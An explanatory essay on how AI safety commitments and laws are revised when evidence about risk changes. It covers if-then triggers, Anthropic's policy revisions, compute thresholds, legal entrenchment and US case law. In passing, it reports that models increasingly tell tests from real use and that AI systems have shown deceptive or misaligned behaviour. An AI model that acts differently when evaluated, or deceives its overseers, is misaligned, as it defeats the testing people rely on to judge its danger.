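# Revising AI Safety Commitments When the Evidence About Risk Changes

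## What a safety commitment consists of and how its risk premise can fail

An AI safety commitment is a rule that ties what AI developers may do to how dangerous their systems are. Some commitments are laws, and others are promises that AI companies have published about their own conduct, mostly since late 2023. Both rest on what their writers believed about the danger at the time, and AI systems change fast enough to make that belief out of date within a year or two. The writers may have overestimated or underestimated the danger, but the rule stays in force until someone with the power to change it does so.

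The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which a model can coach a malicious person without deep expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a biological or chemical weapon that causes a catastrophe. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user reliably fails to get that coaching. It must also keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the restrictions. A developer that cannot do both must not deploy or even store the model until it can. The notes give rough figures for this example. The malicious person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a chance above 10 percent would count as substantial.

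Rules of this form are called if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays if they are not ready. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about when capability X will arrive can accept the same rule. Those who expect it soon get safeguards soon, and those who expect it never to arrive give up little beyond the resources spent on testing. The commitment therefore does not depend on a disputed belief about timing, but it still depends on another disputed belief, that capability X is dangerous and that the test for X detects it.

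### The parts of a commitment

A commitment's risk premise is the factual belief about danger that justifies the commitment. In the weapons example, the premise is roughly that most people cannot make such weapons because they lack the expertise, and that a capable enough model would supply it. This premise depends partly on facts unrelated to AI. The Carnegie Endowment notes that tight controls on precursor materials and DNA synthesis could make the weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. The premise would then be false even though no model had changed.

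The premise also concerns the risk the model would pose without the safeguards. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI have no fixed size. He says that whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developer installs and how it tests them. If he is right, a year without incidents after the safeguards are installed is weak evidence against the premise, because the safeguards may have prevented them.

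The trigger is the stated condition that brings the duty into force. Drafters can define it by the capability itself, which ties it closely to the danger but makes it hard to measure. The ideal test would give novices a model and a laboratory and tell them to make the weapon, but nobody can run such a test. Testers mostly give the model tasks that are strictly easier than the real one, so failure is reassuring but success proves little about whether the model could do the real task. The alternative is a compute threshold, a trigger set at a given amount of training computation. Anyone with the developer's records can check it, but it is only an indirect measure of danger. A pause trigger is one that requires development or deployment to stop until stated safeguards exist.

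A trigger's wording also determines whether a forecast is enough to set it off. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, and a doubling counts if the company either observes or expects it. Anthropic declared on November 10, 2026 that it had met this threshold based on what it expects from future models, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the company's amended prospectus. A day earlier, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The drafters intended the trigger to fire in such a case, so this is not a failure of the premise.

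The duty is what the committed party must do once the trigger is met. For models that could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make such weapons, Anthropic must currently use classifiers (smaller models that screen for dangerous exchanges), access controls and security controls, and continually try to break its own defences. A duty may come with an escape clause, a term that releases the committed party under stated conditions. The Carnegie Endowment's sample clause allows a developer to stop complying if a non-complying rival is close to building more capable models. Invoking such a clause does not revise the commitment, because the release was among its terms from the start.

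The revision rule specifies who can change the commitment and what they must show or publish. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. The company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect, with a log of the differences. The rule sets no standard of evidence, so a change prompted by a new experiment goes through the same steps as one prompted by poor quarterly results.

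The last part of a commitment is the enforcer, whoever can make the committed party perform. A commitment is binding if someone other than that party can legally enforce it. The party that made a voluntary commitment can change or drop it without legal penalty. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary. In place of an outside enforcer, it has a channel for staff to report breaches and a third-party review about once a year. The review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good.

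### How a risk premise fails

The danger may turn out smaller than the drafters assumed. Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company downgraded that trigger to a checkpoint, which prompts more evaluation and faster preparation. Anthropic explained in its changelog that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed these capabilities, at the levels it first considered, called for the stricter safeguards.

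The opposite error, leaving out a danger, is harder to notice because a danger that nobody foresaw has no trigger. The October 2024 revision also added a threshold for AI systems that can significantly advance AI development, on the ground that progress could outpace the company's ability to evaluate the risks. Without such a threshold, a developer can comply fully with its commitment and still take the risk. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more radical argument. It imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause if AI systems showed what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Systems have since done such things or nearly done them, so the post argues that companies should pause as though they had made that commitment. This argument is useful against the habit of moving a threshold each time a model reaches it. But a trigger written in 2020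 would have reflected the beliefs of 2020, some of which deserved revision, as the self-copying threshold did, so even a retroactive trigger should be checked against current evidence.

In a third kind of failure, the danger is as the drafters supposed, but the trigger no longer tracks it. Compute thresholds are a clear example. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements in capability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting the model use more computing power while it works out an answer. A count of training compute leaves out that later computation, so a model below the threshold can come to match the capabilities of older models above it.

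Triggers defined by capability also change over time. In May 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a third-party tracker of company terms, compares the wordings. The old one covered help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one covers models that could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists. According to the tracker, Anthropic calls this a clarification. But substituting for a specialist sounds like a higher bar than assisting a team, and an outsider would want to examine a change that raises the bar in the name of better tracking.

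The evidence can also remain inconclusive. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post announcing its February 2026 policy rewrite, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not establish that the risk was high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before the studies end. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. They add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a test result that shows no danger less reassuring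 than it once was.

Two commitments with the same premise, trigger and duty can have different effects when the evidence is ambiguous, depending on who carries the burden of proof. Safeguards stay on while there is doubt if the developer must show that its model is well short of the threshold, but they stay off if somebody must show that the model has crossed it. Anthropic adopted the first, stricter arrangement in October 2024, and Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

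### Telling a failed premise from other reasons to revise

A safety commitment can become uncomfortable even when its premise about risk still holds. A rival may pull ahead, a new government may want faster growth, or the safeguards may cost three times the estimate, but none of these makes the model less dangerous than everyone thought.

A thought experiment can distinguish a failed risk premise from other reasons for revising a commitment. It supposes that rivals, governments and costs are as they were on the day the commitment began, and that only the evidence about the danger, or about how well the trigger marks it, has changed. If the same revision would still follow, the premise has failed. If the revision makes sense only because rivals, governments or costs have changed, the premise is intact and the reason lies elsewhere. Outsiders can apply this test only if the party making the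 change names a finding that is newer than the commitment and that other people can inspect, since "we now believe" is the right kind of reason but gives them no evidence to check.

The test works better on single changes than on whole documents, since the changes in a new version are often made for different reasons. Besides demoting the trigger, Anthropic's October 2024 revision lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. The stated reason was that the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and Anthropic (2026), on its page of policy updates, also records that the latest round had finished three days late. The change may well have been sensible, but it was made because compliance was difficult and didn't depend on any new belief about danger.

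Unresolved evidence justifies only some revisions. If years of testing fail to show whether models have crossed a threshold, there is good reason to replace it with one that can be measured, or to specify who bears the burden of proof in the meantime. The uncertainty is weak grounds for dropping the duty altogether, because the testing has not shown that the danger is small.

The hardest case is the argument from competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause. In its post, it cited the zone of ambiguity, an anti-regulatory political climate, and requirements at the higher levels that one company could hardly meet alone. Only the ambiguity concerns evidence about risk. In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if one developer stops while less careful ones carry on, the world could end up less safe. A commitment rests on two beliefs: that the model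 is dangerous, and that the duty reduces the danger. The competitor argument is in a sense also a claim about risk, but it challenges only the second belief.

That can be a good ground for revision, but it needs separate treatment because its truth depends on what rivals do, and a company that wants to keep up with them has a strong incentive to find it convincing. Anthropic acknowledges in its own text that the situation "has not yet arisen".

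A company can also become more cautious without new evidence of danger. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report of November 30, 2026, in The Straits Times. Amodei said that neither an incident nor any credible concern about one had prompted the delay. The delay was at the company's discretion, and the company could also choose to end it.

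### Binding force and ease of revision

Whether a commitment is binding does not determine how easily it can be revised, since both laws and promises can be easy or hard to change.

| | Easy to revise | Hard to revise |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | An executive order, which a president can revoke in a day | A statute, which only a legislature can amend |
| **Voluntary** | A published company goal that the company expects to update | A prominent promise to pause, which a company can drop only at a cost in trust |

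The standard example of a binding rule that was easy to undo is the US Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, by contrast, are nonbinding. The company describes them as public goals against which it will grade itself, rather than hard commitments, and says they may change.

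In the voluntary row, "hard" refers to how other people will react. Anthropic faced no procedural obstacle when it dropped its pause promise, because its board could approve the change. Months later, the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduced a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that included the abandoned commitment, and Amodei answered Calvin at length. So the reputational damage is real, but nobody has shown that it is large. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 with a record-breaking stock market debut.

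The most important voluntary commitments here are company safety frameworks, published policies in which developers state what safeguards different model capabilities require. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, turns part of this practice into law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations and requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

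New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers much the same companies as California's law. The bill that reached Governor Kathy Hochul in 2025 went further by banning the deployment of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but she could negotiate changes before signing. The final Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (April 2026).

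The EU AI Act is the broadest of these laws, and it covers frontier developers through its rules for general-purpose models. Under *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which places it in the class of models with systemic risk. The European Commission can change that number by delegated act, a measure that amends non-essential parts of a law using power granted by that law. In California, any new definition of a frontier model has to be passed by the Legislature.

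## What makes a law hard to change

California's Legislature can redefine a frontier model with an ordinary bill, so it is legally free to correct a threshold that turns out to be wrong, but such a bill may never pass. Entrenchment is whatever makes a rule harder to change than it was to adopt. It is formal when the law sets stricter requirements for changing the rule, and practical when a majority is legally free to change the rule but the interests and habits that have formed around it prevent the change.

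### Formal entrenchment

The simplest formal device is a supermajority rule, which requires a larger share of the votes than a simple majority. Constitutional rank gives stronger protection, because an ordinary law cannot override a constitutional rule. Amending the US Constitution usually takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress to propose the change and three-quarters of the states to ratify it. A treaty also involves other countries. The President needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify one. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) notes that if a later Congress passes a contrary statute, the country's obligations under international law remain.

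An ordinary statute generally gets no such protection, because one legislature cannot bind the next. If two statutes conflict, the later one prevails. Ohio once passed a law that "permanently established" Canfield as the county seat, and a later legislature moved the seat anyway. The US Supreme Court allowed this in 1879. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) quotes the Court's reasoning that every legislature has the same power as its predecessors and must be able to respond to "varying circumstances and present exigencies". State courts have ruled similarly. According to the Institute for Justice's *State Con Law Case of the Week*, South Carolina's Supreme Court struck down a statutory two-thirds requirement because the legislature acts by majority vote unless the constitution provides otherwise.

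Milder forms of entrenchment exist. Under the US National Emergencies Act, a later law overrides the Act only if it names the Act and declares that it is overriding it. A simple majority can still repeal the Act, but not by implication.

Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, and the Senate's rules carry over from one Congress to the next unless senators change them by the procedure the rules set. FindLaw's *Can the Senate Bind Itself* says changing the rules takes 67 votes. It suggests that the Supreme Court would disapprove of that requirement but would probably refuse to hear the case. In 2013 and 2017, however, Senate majorities got around the debate rule for nominations by voting to reinterpret it.

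### Should a legislature be able to bind its successors?

Posner and Vermeule think the rule against binding successors has no good justification. Their running example is a statute that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds vote to repeal the ban.

A law can ban something and require a two-thirds vote to lift the ban. A later majority might try to repeal the two-thirds clause first, by a simple majority vote, and then the ban. The drafters can prevent this by making the clause protect itself too, so that removing either part requires a two-thirds vote.

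The next premise is that the Constitution does not forbid entrenchment. Article I gives legislative power to Congress without dividing that power between one Congress and the next. Article V covers amendments to the Constitution, which an entrenched statute could not alter. But Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) argue in *Symmetric Entrenchment* that the Constitution's original meaning rules out entrenched statutes, and that allowing them would in effect let Congress pass constitutional amendments by majority vote. Both sides claim support from James Madison.

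Posner and Vermeule also answer the Ohio decision's point about equal power. If every legislature may bind later ones, all of them still have the same power. And nobody objects when a legislature gives a law an expiry date, although that also shapes what a later legislature will face.

Their most important premise is that ordinary laws already bind the future. Suppose Congress replaces a park's concrete paths with gravel instead of banning bicycles there. A later majority that wants cycling has to pay for new concrete, and if it won't pay, the earlier majority has got its way. Nobody calls the gravel unconstitutional, so they argue that nobody should object to a two-thirds clause that also makes cycling harder to restore. The comparison does show that every legislature burdens its successors. But a bare majority that cares enough about cycling can pay for concrete, whereas under the two-thirds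 clause it loses however much it cares.

The remaining premise is that binding the future can be useful. A government borrows more cheaply if lenders know that a later majority cannot easily repudiate the debt, and people can plan around a law that will last. Levinson and Sachs summarise the objections of critics, including Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*. These critics argue that entrenchment locks in mistakes, because later legislatures know more than earlier ones, and that it would let a majority with extreme views do more damage. Posner and Vermeule accept that lost information is a drawback, but they would weigh it against the value of commitment case by case.

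They also decline to say whether courts should enforce an entrenched law against a later legislature that ignores it. Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, considers their whole case incoherent without an answer. He also fears that interest groups would use entrenchment to secure favours at the expense of later generations.

Rappaport and McGinnis offer a compromise. They presume that an entrenched law is desirable only if the legislature passed it by the same supermajority that repeal would require. Requiring a supermajority for passage should produce better laws, which makes up for the danger of making them hard to repeal.

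For AI safety law, the critics' point about information seems the strongest. Requiring a two-thirds vote to change a compute threshold would make the threshold hard to change even after it had stopped tracking danger. The compromise would not help much either. A large majority at enactment offers some protection against a hasty or partisan law, but the evidence can still change after legislators vote almost unanimously on the best evidence of the day.

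### Entrenchment without formal barriers

Legislatures seldom try to pass unrepealable statutes. Levinson and Sachs argue that politicians can get the same result in other ways, which they call functional entrenchment. Their best-known example is Social Security, the US public pension programme. Congress could repeal it by an ordinary vote, but the programme created a large group of beneficiaries who defend it. President Franklin Roosevelt intended this, and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it.

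A coalition can make a law less likely to be repealed in several ways without changing the procedure for repeal. Levinson and Sachs imagine a coalition that wants strict climate rules and expects to lose power soon. It could create tradeable emissions permits, which would encourage interest groups with a stake in the system to form. It could try to drive polluting industries abroad, where they would have less say in domestic politics. It could also give broad powers to a sympathetic agency, which might be more insulated from change than Congress.

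An AI safety law could acquire defenders in much the same way. A developer that has already paid for testing staff and tighter security may prefer to keep a rule that new rivals would also have to pay to meet. Firms that sell audits would lose business if audits became optional, and the agency in charge could lose staff and budget. These groups also know the most about whether the rule works, so a legislature reviewing it would depend on advice from people with a stake in the answer.

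A law can also last because nobody gets round to changing it. Legislatures have limited time, and revising an outdated threshold has to compete with budgets and emergencies. Posner and Vermeule list inertia as one reason earlier legislatures have more practical power than later ones.

A law can last a long time without being entrenched. Levinson and Sachs point out that laws against homicide last because people still want them, and they allow that the same may be true of Social Security. A better test than age is whether a majority would enact the rule today if it did not exist.

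### How a law can outlive its support

A law can stay in force even when the evidence no longer supports it, because changing a statute takes the agreement of several actors. Each stage where one of them can block the change is called a veto point.

Suppose a statute requires safety tests for models above a compute threshold, and new evidence shows that the threshold no longer identifies the dangerous models. The House, the Senate and the President can keep the statute, repeal it, or replace the threshold with a trigger based on capabilities. The House thinks the tests waste money and fears that a capability trigger would cover even more companies. The Senate wants the capability trigger and thinks testing the wrong models is worse than having no law. The President also wants the capability trigger, but thinks a poor threshold is better than no law.

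| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **House** | Repeal | Keep | Replace |
| **Senate** | Replace | Repeal | Keep |
| **President** | Replace | Keep | Repeal |

Keeping the statute is not the first choice of the House, the Senate or the President. The House and Senate would rather repeal it, and the Senate and President would rather replace it. If there were no law, the House and Senate would both refuse to pass this one. But the President vetoes repeal and the House blocks replacement, so the statute stays in force, assuming that Congress lacks the two-thirds majorities it needs to override a veto. The procedure is no stricter than it was when the statute passed. The statute is hard to change because the three no longer agree, and the existing law stays in force when they disagree.

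New evidence about risk breaks this deadlock only if it persuades the actor blocking the change. The replacement would pass if the evidence convinced the House that a capability trigger was better than the old threshold, but not if it only made the Senate even surer of its view. A bargain might also work, for instance if the Senate gave the House something it wanted in another bill.

Gilbert argues in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* that entrenchment makes legal change incremental as well as difficult, so the changes that do pass may be small. Small changes are tolerable when a threshold needs a slight adjustment, but less so when it is based on the wrong measure.

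Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) found in *Resistance to Reform* that a majority can vote down a reform even when everyone knows it would benefit a majority. This can also keep a rule in place after it has stopped being useful, even without veto points.

Their example is a trade reform in an economy with two sectors. The reform helps one sector, where 40 percent of people work, and hurts the other, where 60 percent work. It also leads a third of the people in the second sector to move to the first. The original 40 percent and the 20 percent who moved are each better off by 0.2, while the remaining 40 percent are each worse off by the same amount. If people knew in advance who would move, the reform would pass by 60 to 40.

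They don't know, however. Anyone in the second sector has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2, so the expected result is

(1/3 × 0.2) − (2/3 × 0.2) ≈ −0.067.

All 60 percent therefore vote no, and the reform fails. The voters in this model are rational and don't mind risk. They already know that the reform would raise total income, so further proof of its overall benefit would not change any votes. A proposal to replace a compute threshold with a capability trigger could fail for the same reason. Even if researchers proved that the new trigger tracks danger better, companies that could not tell which of their AI models it would cover might still oppose it.

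Uncertainty can also help a bad reform to pass. In a second example, 90 percent of people start in the sector that the reform hurts. The reform leaves 30 percent of the population better off by 0.3 each and 70 percent worse off by about 0.067 each. Beforehand, each person in the larger sector expects a small gain of 0.015, so the reform passes. Most people then regret it, but because they have seen how they fared, they can reverse it at the next vote. Voters who reject a good reform never learn how they would have fared, so they keep rejecting it. Fernandez and Rodrik attribute the bias toward the status quo to this difference.

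*Resistance to Reform* uses the model to explain trade reform in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey. In each country, an authoritarian government imposed the reform against the wishes of business, and business later became its firmest defender. These cases fit the model, but four cases cannot rule out other explanations. Ciccone (2004), in a comment with the same title, used the model to show that uncertainty can also favour change. A reform gives people a reason to move into the activities that benefit from it, and those who have moved will vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known the outcome in advance. The bias against reform is therefore possible but not universal, and has to be checked for in each case.

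### The routes of change compared

The procedures for changing a rule differ in how many people have to agree and in whether those people have to look at evidence. In the United States, the main routes are these:

| Type of rule | Who must agree | Usual steps | Must they consider new risk evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constitution** | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states | Proposal, then ratification by the states | No |
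| **Treaty** | The President, two-thirds of the Senate and the other parties | Negotiation, Senate consent, ratification | Only if the treaty requires it |
| **Statute** | Both houses and the President, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Bill, committee, votes, signature | No |
| **Agency rule** | The agency, within the powers Congress gave it | Published proposal, public comment, final rule with reasons | Usually yes, if it is significant and someone raises it in the comments |
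| **Executive order** | The President | A new signed order | No |
| **Guidance** | The agency that issued it | Revision and publication, often without public comment | Generally no |
| **Company policy** | The company's management or board | Drafting, internal approval, publication | Only if the policy or a law requires it |

Agency rules are the exception in the last column. An agency that changes a rule normally has to answer the significant comments it receives and explain its choice, and a court can set the change aside if the explanation ignores an important part of the problem. A president can revoke an executive order, and Congress and the states can amend the Constitution, without giving any reason about risk. A demanding procedure therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone has examined the evidence.

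The common view that statutes are permanent and company policies are flexible is right in two respects. Most statutes stay in force until a legislature repeals them, and changing a statute requires more people to agree. When Anthropic's board approves a new version of the company's safety policy, no second chamber or president can block it.

But legislatures can act quickly when the actors at each veto point agree. The Gramm-Rudman Act of 1985 capped the US federal deficit, and Posner and Vermeule note that Congress raised or overrode the caps several times by simple majority. Legislatures have changed AI laws too. Colorado has repealed its AI Act, and the EU has postponed its own AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

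Company policies can be harder to change than the approval procedure suggests. If a company writes a safeguard into its contracts with customers, it may need their consent to drop it. Employees who joined because of a safety policy may resist its removal or leave, and the teams that run the tests have a stake in keeping them, much as beneficiaries do in a pension programme. The strength of this resistance varies by company, and at Anthropic it was not enough to keep the promise to pause in place.

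## Whether a law loses force when its facts no longer hold

A statute normally stays in force after the facts behind it have changed. If the legislature doesn't amend an outdated safety law, the people it binds can only hope that a court will refuse to enforce it, and courts do so only in narrow circumstances. Agency rules are easier to challenge because agencies have to give reasons for them, but even then a court tends to send the question back to the agency.

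Suppose Congress bans training runs that use more than 10^26 computational operations, because legislators believe the resulting models would help people without expertise make biological weapons. Some years later, researchers test many models trained above this limit in other countries and find that they give no meaningful help. An American developer then asks a court to set the ban aside.

### US statutes

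The developer's best precedent is a case about rent control in Washington, D.C. The First World War had filled the city with government workers, and in 1919 Congress allowed a commission to set rents for two years. Congress extended the law in 1921 and again in May 1922, this time to 1924, declaring that the emergency still existed. In August 1922 the commission cut the rents at the Chastleton apartment house. The owners sued, arguing the emergency was over.

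In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that a law depending on an emergency, or on some other state of facts, "may cease to operate if the emergency ceases or the facts change". He gave some weight to what Congress had declared about conditions in 1922, but called its declaration about the future "no more than prophecy". The government had since cut its demand for workers in Washington, and an affidavit described a good deal of new building. Going only on facts the judges could take as common knowledge, Holmes thought the law had lapsed by 1924. But the case depended on conditions in 1922, so the Court sent it back to a lower court to determine what those conditions were.

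The facts mattered so much in this case because the emergency justified a law that the owners' constitutional property rights would ordinarily have ruled out. A law that Congress could pass in ordinary times would not become invalid when an emergency ended.

The Court repeated the principle in a dispute about milk, but this time it did not help the challenger. The Filled Milk Act of 1923 banned the interstate shipment of milk made by replacing the butterfat with another fat. Congressional committees had concluded that this milk left children undernourished, because it lacked the vitamins in butterfat, and that buyers could not tell it from real milk. Prosecutors charged a company with shipping Milnut, a mixture of condensed skimmed milk and coconut oil.

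In *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a challenger can attack a statute by showing that the facts behind it no longer exist. However, it allowed judges to ask only whether any facts, known or reasonably assumed, could support the law. Whether to regulate filled milk was at least debatable, so the decision belonged to Congress, and neither a judge nor a jury could overrule it by weighing the evidence. US courts apply this deferential test, called rational-basis review, to most economic regulation.

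The company returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1944. It now argued that its products were nutritionally sufficient and that it did not sell them as milk. It lost again. The law's nutritional premise had weakened, but the Court upheld the law on a second premise, that shoppers might still confuse the products with milk.

The company later renamed itself Milnot, after its product, by then a blend of fat-free milk and soybean oil with added vitamins. It sold the blend only in the states where it made it. It finally won in *Milnot Company v. Richardson* (1972), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Illinois. Both sides agreed on the facts, and the record showed that the product was wholesome. At least six rival products looked almost identical to milk but could legally cross state lines because they fell outside the Act's definition of filled milk. The judge found that the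 old risk of confusion had disappeared, and that any remaining risk was at least as great with the rivals. He ruled that the company could sue again despite its earlier defeats because conditions had changed, and that applying the Act to Milnot was now irrational.

This was 28 years after the company's last defeat. Eleven states had already dropped their own filled-milk laws, five by repeal and six through court rulings. The district court ruled for Milnot because the law treated its product differently from others that had become almost the same, not solely because the product was wholesome. The judgment protected only Milnot's right to ship its product.

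The best-known modern case is the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which required certain states and counties to get federal approval before they changed any voting rule. Under the Act's formula, these were places that used literacy tests or similar devices and had registration or turnout below 50 percent in the 1964 presidential election. Congress meant these provisions to last five years but kept renewing them. In 2006 it extended them for another 25 years with a formula that still relied on data from the 1960s and early 1970s.

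In Mississippi, the voter registration rate in 1965 was 63 percentage points higher for white residents than for Black residents, but by 2004 the Black rate was almost 4 points higher. The Attorney General objected to 14.2 percent of proposed voting changes in the first decade of the approval requirement, and to 0.16 percent in the last decade before the 2006 renewal.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the formula by five votes to four in *Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder* (2013). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that current needs must justify current burdens, and that Congress could not single out states on the basis of 40-year-old facts. Congress had gathered new evidence of discrimination before it renewed the law, but had not used it to write a new formula. The majority refused to "try our hand at updating the statute ourselves" and left that task to Congress.

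The government argued that discrimination had fallen partly because the approval requirement deterred it. The majority replied that this argument would protect the requirement from review forever, however good a state's record became. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected in dissent that the majority was treating the law's success as a reason to end it. She thought the decision belonged to Congress, which had compiled more than 15,000 pages of evidence and renewed the Act by 390 votes to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. Both sides have a point, and the same dispute could arise over a year with few incidents under AI safeguards. The compute ban in the hypothetical avoids this dispute because the evidence comes from countries where the ban did not apply.

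### Why the compute ban would probably survive

The developer could not rely much on *Shelby County*. The U.S. Supreme Court stressed in that case that the Voting Rights Act was unusual because it intruded on powers states normally hold and treated some states worse than others. A ban on training large models does neither, so a court would most likely apply rational-basis review.

Under that test, a developer would need much more than good evidence of safety. The government would only have to show that the danger was still debatable, and with AI it nearly always could. Models can behave differently in tests than in real use, as Bengio and colleagues reported, and users may later find ways to get more out of a model than the testers did. A court could uphold the ban on either ground even if most specialists thought these concerns were minor.

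If the studies ruled out help with biological weapons, the government could still defend the law by arguing that models of this size might assist cyberattacks. Under *Carolene Products*, courts presume that facts exist to support a law of this kind, even if Congress recorded none. The challenger therefore has to defeat every plausible justification, including ones that nobody mentioned when the law passed.

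A better argument would follow Milnot's. If later improvements have let some models below the limit catch up with banned ones, the developer could argue that the law now bans some models and allows others with no important difference between them. The developer might win, but courts elsewhere do not have to follow a 1972 district court ruling, and *Carolene Products* also allows a legislature to address one part of a problem and leave the rest.

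A company with an unusual model could make a narrower claim. If it wanted to train a very large weather-forecasting model, for example, it could argue that the ban makes no sense for a model so unlike the ones Congress feared. The U.S. Supreme Court left room for such claims in 1938, though it said that the difficulty of administering an exception also counts. If inspectors could not easily tell a weather model from a disguised general-purpose one, the company might lose too.

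A footnote in the 1938 opinion also suggested that judges may defer less when a law appears to conflict with a specific constitutional right. A developer that could persuade a court to treat training as protected speech would therefore have a better chance of success. The litigation over Colorado's AI Act did not rest on changed evidence about risk, so it gives little guidance on how a court would treat such evidence.

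Courts have sensible reasons to defer to the legislature. Judges are poorly placed to decide whether a model is dangerous, and a wrong decision to lift a ban could be hard to undo. But the legislature may be deadlocked in the way the last section described, in which case the ban stays in place.

### US agency rules

Suppose instead that Congress told an agency to set the compute limit at whatever level protects the public, and the agency chose 10^26. The new studies would then matter more, because an agency has only the powers Congress gave it and must connect its rules to the purpose of those powers.

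The closest precedent is *Geller v. Federal Communications Commission* (1979), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies. In 1972 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted cable television rules based on a compromise between broadcasters, cable companies and copyright owners. The rules were meant mainly to help Congress pass a new copyright law. Henry Geller, a Washington resident, asked the commission in 1974 to reconsider them. Congress revised copyright law in October 1976, and six weeks later the commission denied Geller's request.

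Geller missed the 60-day deadline for challenging the adoption of the rules by almost five years. But the D.C. Circuit let him challenge the commission's refusal to re-examine them, because his complaint that the rules had served their purpose could not arise until the copyright law passed. The commission had never found that the rules served the public in any other way. The court cancelled the refusal and ordered the commission to determine whether the rules still served the public, but it did not repeal them.

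In the hypothetical, the developer would petition the agency to raise the limit and attach the new studies. If the agency dismissed them without serious consideration, a court could order it to reconsider. The limit would stay in force in the meantime, and the agency could keep it by giving a reasonable explanation, such as doubts about the studies' methods. A limit that never had evidence behind it would be easier to challenge. In *Home Box Office, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, the D.C. Circuit struck down restrictions on cable programming because nothing in the record showed a need for them.

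All this assumes that the agency has discretion. If Congress wrote the number into the statute, the agency could not relax it, however strong the evidence. Courts took a similarly strict view of the Delaney Clause, a US ban on cancer-causing food additives.

An agency also has to justify lifting a limit it set itself. In 1981 the US road safety agency dropped a requirement for passive restraints, such as airbags and automatic seat belts, which protect people in a car without any action on their part. It reasoned that carmakers would mostly install automatic belts that people could detach, so the requirement might save few lives. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co* (1983), finding that the agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. The Court held that withdrawing a safety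 standard has to meet the same test as adopting one. The Secretary of Transportation later adopted a passive-restraint rule that took effect in stages from September 1986, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

The rescission had followed a change of president. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in part, thought a new administration could reasonably reassess a programme's costs and benefits, provided it stayed within the law. The Supreme Court came closer to his view in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). That case arose after the Federal Communications Commission, which had long tolerated isolated swear words in broadcasts, decided to treat them as indecent.

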